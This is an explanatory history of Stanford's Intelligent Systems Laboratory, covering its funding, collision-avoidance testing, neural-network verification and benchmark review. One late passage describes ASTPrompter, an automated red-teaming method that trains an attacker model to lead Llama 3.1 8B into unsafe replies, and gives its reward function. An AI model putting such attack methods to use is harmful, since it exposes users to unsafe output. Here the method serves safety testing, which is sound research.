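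The work soon attracted companies. Avionics Today's *uAvionix DJI Stanford Look to Use UAS Speed Changes to Enhance Sense* (2016) reported that the drone manufacturer DJI and uAvionix were working with Stanford to put a paper by Mueller and Kochenderfer into practice. The laboratory continued to study the idea, and in 2022 Kochenderfer co-wrote a conference paper on the collision risk and operational effects of telling aircraft to change speed.

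The drone research also faced a problem that ACAS X had already faced. Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone (2016) warned that regulators and operators will often, "and sometimes rightly", distrust an optimized system as too complex and unpredictable, even if it does well in simulation. They added that even in the best case somebody has to develop the tools to validate the system, which had been slow and expensive for ACAS X, the replacement for TCAS. A better algorithm was therefore not much use to a drone company unless someone could show that it was safe.

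SISL's students now come from computer science, mechanical engineering, and computational and mathematical engineering as well as from aeronautics and astronautics. The laboratory's home page doesn't give student or alumni numbers, but its output gives a rough idea of its growth. Stanford University lists 29 publications by Kochenderfer for 2024 alone, not counting a duplicate entry for a paper on wildfires. Many have co-authors from other groups, however, so the number reflects how widely he collaborates more than how many people work for him.

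The laboratory has also produced software for other researchers. The best-known package is POMDPs.jl, an open-source program in the Julia programming language. A user describes a decision problem once and can then try different solution methods without rewriting the model, which helps because the best approximation depends on the problem. Kochenderfer's 2024 publications also include papers on Satisfiability.jl, a Julia package for logic problems, and PyroRL, a simulated environment for planning wildfire evacuations.

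The textbooks probably reach more people than the software. Kochenderfer is an author of three, all published by MIT Press. *Decision Making under Uncertainty: Theory and Application* came out in 2015, two years after he moved to Stanford, and covers the kind of models described earlier in the parked van example. *Algorithms for Optimization* (2019) covers the more general problem of finding the best design or set of numbers. *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022) returns to choosing actions when the outcome is uncertain. A fourth book, on validation, is part of the laboratory's later work.

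### Who paid

No total budget for SISL is public. American university laboratories usually get their research money from many grants and contracts, each with its own sponsor and term, and professors have no general duty to publish the total. The sponsors are therefore easier to identify than the amounts.

A list that circulates online includes six sponsors: the FAA, Lincoln Laboratory, NASA, the National Science Foundation, Bosch and SAP. It cites no grants, projects or years. The first three are plausible because Kochenderfer had developed the early ACAS X algorithms at Lincoln for the FAA, and SISL worked with NASA on drone traffic. But shared projects don't prove that these organizations funded the laboratory. Kochenderfer has also remained a consultant to Lincoln Laboratory, according to *Dr. Mykel Kochenderfer*, an instructor's biography, but that is a personal arrangement and doesn't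 prove that Lincoln funded SISL. The National Science Foundation, Bosch and SAP are plausible sponsors too, but the list alone is weak evidence for them.

The evidence of funding from defence and philanthropy is firmer. In 2017 Kochenderfer won a Young Faculty Award, which funds research by early-career professors, from DARPA, the US military's research agency, according to the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory's *Mykel John Kochenderfer*. More recently, the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences included his project on the safety of large language models in its Science of Trustworthy AI programme.

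| Organization | Year | Project | Connection with SISL |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 2015 | Drone traffic management | One of more than 130 laboratories in the partnership |
| DJI and uAvionix | 2016 | Avoiding collisions by changing speed | Collaboration with Stanford |
| DARPA | 2017 | Young Faculty Award | Research award to Kochenderfer |
| Schmidt Sciences | Undated | Safety of large language models | Project led by Kochenderfer |
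| Toyota | 2015 | SAIL-Toyota Center for AI Research | $25 million for the whole centre |

The largest sum in the table is Toyota's $25 million commitment to the SAIL-Toyota Center for AI Research, a joint effort with Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. Kochenderfer has directed the centre since 2018, but Toyota made the commitment three years earlier and the centre also supports other Stanford researchers, so the full amount is not SISL's income.

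The same caution applies to a NASA award for research on aviation autonomy. It went to a team from several universities, so SISL could have received only a share of it.

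## How did the research move from aircraft to testing autonomous systems and AI?

Aircraft take up a smaller share of SISL's research than they used to, but most of the newer work is about cars, robots and general planning methods rather than AI safety. The laboratory's methods for testing AI grew out of its work on aircraft.

### What the paper titles show

The table below sorts the papers Stanford University lists for Kochenderfer from 2015, 2019 and 2024 by title alone. Titles that mention testing, verifying or guaranteeing safety go under validation and verification, whatever machine is involved. Titles about wildfires, energy, medicine and similar subjects go under other uses, even if they also mention aircraft. Drones otherwise count as aviation, and titles that name no application count as general methods.

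| Theme | 2015 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Driving and robotics | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Validation and verification | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Language models and AI benchmarks | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Other uses | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| General methods | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| Total | 12 | 41 | 29 |

Aviation fell from half of Kochenderfer's paper titles in 2015 to a fifth in 2019. The number of aviation papers rose over that period, but the number on other subjects rose much more. By 2024 driving and robotics was the largest group, and other applications included geothermal energy, ambulance routing and mechanical ventilators.

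The zero for 2024 exaggerates the change. That year's one validation paper tested a runway detector for a cargo aircraft, and another paper, on estimating position from camera images, appeared at an avionics conference. In 2023 the laboratory had also published a dataset for detecting other aircraft with a camera. The list omits some AI research, including a 2024 paper on language models, and several titles could reasonably go in a different group. It also stops in 2024, so it can't show how much of the laboratory's work has been about language models since then.

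### Searching for the likeliest failure

Ordinary simulation was already slow for the parked van, and a good collision avoidance system fails far less often. If a system fails with probability *p*, an estimate of *p* from *n* random runs has a relative standard error of about 1/√(*np*). Reducing that error to 10 per cent therefore takes about 100 failures. At a failure probability of one in a million, that means 100 million runs, or more than three years at one run per second.

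In 2015 Ritchie Lee, Kochenderfer and three colleagues presented a faster way to find failures in ACAS X. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set out the method in full. Collision avoidance software chooses actions that keep aircraft apart. Adaptive stress testing adds a second program that chooses disturbances, such as a pilot's turns and climbs, to bring them together. The aim is to find the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure:

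maximize ∏ p(x_t | s_t), subject to s_end ∈ E.

Here x_t is the disturbance at step *t*, s_t is the state of the simulation, and E is the set of failures. The probabilities matter because almost any system can fail if the disturbances are unusual enough.

Suppose an encounter can end in a near midair collision in two ways. In one, a pilot makes three slightly unusual moves, each with a probability of 0.1, so the sequence has a probability of 0.001. In the other, the pilot makes two ordinary moves, each with a probability of 0.9, and one extreme dive with a probability of 0.0001, so the sequence has a probability of about 0.00008. The search should return the three unusual moves, which are about 12 times as likely.

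The second program uses reinforcement learning, the subject of Kochenderfer's thesis. It receives a large reward for a failure. If a run ends safely, the program receives a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other, which encourages it to find nearer misses. At each step it also receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among sequences that end in failure, the most likely one has the highest total.

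The FAA had supplied the ACAS X prototype as a compiled program, and the researchers could not read its internal state. They worked around this by controlling the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds reproduce the same encounter, so the search can return to a promising moment and try a different continuation.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near midair collisions in 18. With three aircraft, they found them in 25 of 100 encounters. In a separate comparison on a laptop, ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time as the search. The 18 per cent is not a collision rate, because the encounters started from dangerous positions and the program tried 2,000 versions of each.

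Many of the failures required very unusual flying, such as a pilot flying hard against the advisory before obeying it. In one of the three-aircraft failures, which was more important for the designers, each aircraft received conflicting coordination messages from the other two. All three were told to fly at the same vertical rate, so they closed in without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew about this problem, and both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it.

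The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched 2,700 encounters for cases in which only one failed. They found 28 near midair collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it tends to alert late, which leaves little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

These searches can miss failures, and they don't estimate the total probability of failure. The simulation also had perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so it could not reveal failures caused by bad sensor readings or pilots who ignored advisories. But the method needs only a simulator, a definition of failure and probabilities for the disturbances, so it was easy to apply to other systems. By 2018 the laboratory was using it on automated cars.

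### Proofs about small neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, brought neural networks into the laboratory's safety work. Its table of scores for each advisory took up more than 2 GB, and engineers worried that certified aircraft computers would not have enough memory for it. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that 45 small networks could replace the table in less than 3 MB.

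The networks were harder to check than the table because they also produced advice for every point between the table's finite number of entries. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out bad advice in situations they didn't cover.

Reluplex is a program that tries to settle such questions by proof. An engineer states a property, such as "the network never reports 'clear of conflict' when an intruder is close and directly ahead", and Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. Any input it finds is an example of the fault. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the range.

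The networks are hard to verify because of their basic unit, the ReLU, or max(0, *x*). It passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into zero, so each unit has two cases. The number of possible combinations doubles with each unit, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. In *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), Kuper, Katz and colleagues explained that this growth had limited earlier solvers to much smaller networks.

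But many combinations are impossible. If one unit computes max(0, *x*) and another computes max(0, −*x*), they can't both output a positive number, because *x* can't be both positive and negative. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. It lets a unit's input and output be inconsistent temporarily and repairs them as it goes. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repeated repairs, and splitting about 10 per cent of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

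The team checked ten properties. Six held on every network tested, including two requiring that the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. A seventh held on 41 of 45 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the other four. It also timed out when checking that one network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart vertically.

The other two properties failed. For one, Reluplex found an input for which a network's advice differed from the table's, confirming a fault that had also appeared in simulation. The team planned to retrain the network. For the other, 35 networks sometimes ranked "clear of conflict" as the worst option even when the intruder was distant and slow. The researchers accepted this because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice.

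Reluplex could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could, but these networks were still tiny by the standards of modern AI. Some proofs took many hours, and rounding errors meant that the results were not completely certain. The proofs also covered only the networks' advice, not whether aircraft following it would avoid collisions. In 2019 many of the same researchers published Marabou, another framework for verifying neural networks.

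### How often does a runway detector fail?

Larger networks need a method that treats the system as a black box, as adaptive stress testing does, but also estimates how often it fails. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues developed such a method in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) and tested it on a neural network that finds runways in camera images. Xwing, a company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft, funded the work, and two of its engineers were co-authors. The journal version came out in 2024.

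The researchers used a flight simulator to produce images from different distances and angles of approach. A failure meant that the network did not detect the runway. They fitted a statistical model to the results to predict whether the network would fail at untested combinations of distance and angle, and how uncertain each prediction was. In every round they tested three new combinations: one where the model was uncertain, one near the predicted edge of a failure region, and one inside a region where failures seemed likely to matter in normal flight.

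After 999 tests they had found 571 failures, where random sampling would have produced about six. That doesn't mean the detector fails 57 per cent of the time, because the method deliberately looks for trouble. To estimate the real rate, the researchers covered the whole range with a grid and weighted each point by how often an aircraft would be there:

P(failure) ≈ Σ p(x_i) g(x_i) / Σ p(x_i).

Here p(x_i) is the weight of a point, and g(x_i) is 1 if the model predicts a failure there and 0 otherwise. Unusual approach angles produce many failures but have little weight. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058, or about one image in 170. Random sampling would need around 17,000 images to estimate a rate that low with a standard error of 10 per cent of the rate.

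Nobody knows the detector's true failure rate, so the team also tried the method on three invented problems with known answers. Its estimates were within 1 per cent of the correct answer on all three. But these problems and the runway test each had only two variables. Real landing approaches also vary in weather, time of day and the aircraft's roll, and each extra variable makes the search harder.

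The weights are another source of error. Moss and colleagues assumed that approach angles cluster around 3 degrees, and stressed that the estimate depends heavily on such assumptions. They suggested learning the weights from recorded flights. They also reported that the work was supplementing the FAA certification process for Xwing's aircraft, so this research on testing AI was still aviation research.

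Kochenderfer's fourth textbook, *Algorithms for Validation*, is about this kind of testing. His Stanford University and Stanford HAI profiles list his three MIT Press books but not this one, so its publication status is unclear.

### From aircraft to language models

Kochenderfer has co-directed the Stanford Center for AI Safety since 2018, before chatbots made language models a popular subject. Stanford University's *Our People* lists Clark Barrett and Grace Gao as the other co-directors and Kiana Jafari as executive director. Barrett co-authored Reluplex, and Gao works on navigation in Kochenderfer's department. The centre's work still includes aerospace, with students studying topics that range from positioning on the Moon to AI alignment.

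There is good reason to doubt that aviation methods will work on language models. Engineers agree on what counts as a near midair collision, and they have traffic models fitted to radar data. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) could therefore define the ACAS X problem using a near midair collision as the failure event and the simulator's known probabilities. Researchers testing language models have no agreed boundary between safe and harmful text, and no comparable data on what people will type.

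The laboratory's answer is to use substitutes for both. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, trained one language model to continue ordinary conversations in ways that led another model to produce unsafe text. For the definition of failure they used Llama Guard, a program that classifies text as safe or unsafe. For the traffic model they used the tested model's own probabilities: a prompt counts as likely if the tested model might have written it itself. The reward is

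R = αU(s′) + ζU(a, s′) + γ log p(a | s) / length(a).

U is Llama Guard's estimate of how likely a text is to be unsafe, *s* is the conversation so far, *a* is the attacker's addition and *s′* is the reply. The first two terms reward unsafe replies and unsafe exchanges. The third rewards likely wording, averaged over the length of the addition. The constants α, ζ and γ set the balance between the three terms.

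The researchers started from harmless Reddit conversations and tested the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Their attacker drew unsafe replies from it 39 per cent of the time, against 7.4 per cent for the next best method. The attacker's wording was only slightly less likely than an untrained attacker's. In a small follow-up experiment, the researchers used the attacks to train an older model, GPT-2, to be safer. Llama Guard rated GPT-2's replies about 45 per cent less unsafe after the training, but the score for the whole exchange fell by only 12 to 15 per cent.

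This shows that the search method carries over, but it only partly answers the objection. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that Llama Guard classifies the text without accounting for the social setting, so its mistakes affect the results. The tested model's probabilities also describe what the model might write, which may differ from what users ask. An encounter model can be checked against radar data, but the probabilities used in its place have no such check. The method can find failures for developers to fix, but it can't yet estimate how often a model will fail in use. The main tests also used models without the later training that companies give to chatbots.

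Kochenderfer is continuing this line of work with support from Schmidt Sciences, which describes his project as an automated framework for evaluating language models with adaptive stress testing. Schmidt Sciences has not listed any results from the project. *ASTPrompter* uses the same approach, but it is unclear whether Schmidt Sciences funded it.

### Checking the tests themselves

Most developers use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a scoring method, to compare language models. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) examined how well researchers build these benchmarks. They interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers, and drew up 46 criteria covering a benchmark's design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. At least two team members reviewed each of 24 benchmarks, 16 of them for large general-purpose models. A benchmark earned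 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each criterion, and an average of 10 meant it was reasonably good.

Scores averaged 10.8 for design but only 6.2 for implementation. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had the lowest overall score at 5.5. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scored 11.0. Companies often reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

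For 17 of the 24 benchmarks, the developers had not supplied an easy way to reproduce the original results. For 14, they had neither run the same model several times nor reported statistical uncertainty. Without this information, a small lead can be meaningless. If two models answer 80 and 82 per cent of 500 questions correctly, each score has a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

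Reuel and colleagues gave every criterion equal weight, so a contact address counts as much as a clear definition of what the benchmark measures. Their scores don't establish whether a benchmark measures the ability or risk it is supposed to. They thought checking this would take experts in each subject and would be especially hard for qualities such as factual accuracy, which depend partly on how people use a model. Developers disclose little about real conversations, so benchmark designers face the same shortage of data as the researchers who stress-test language models.
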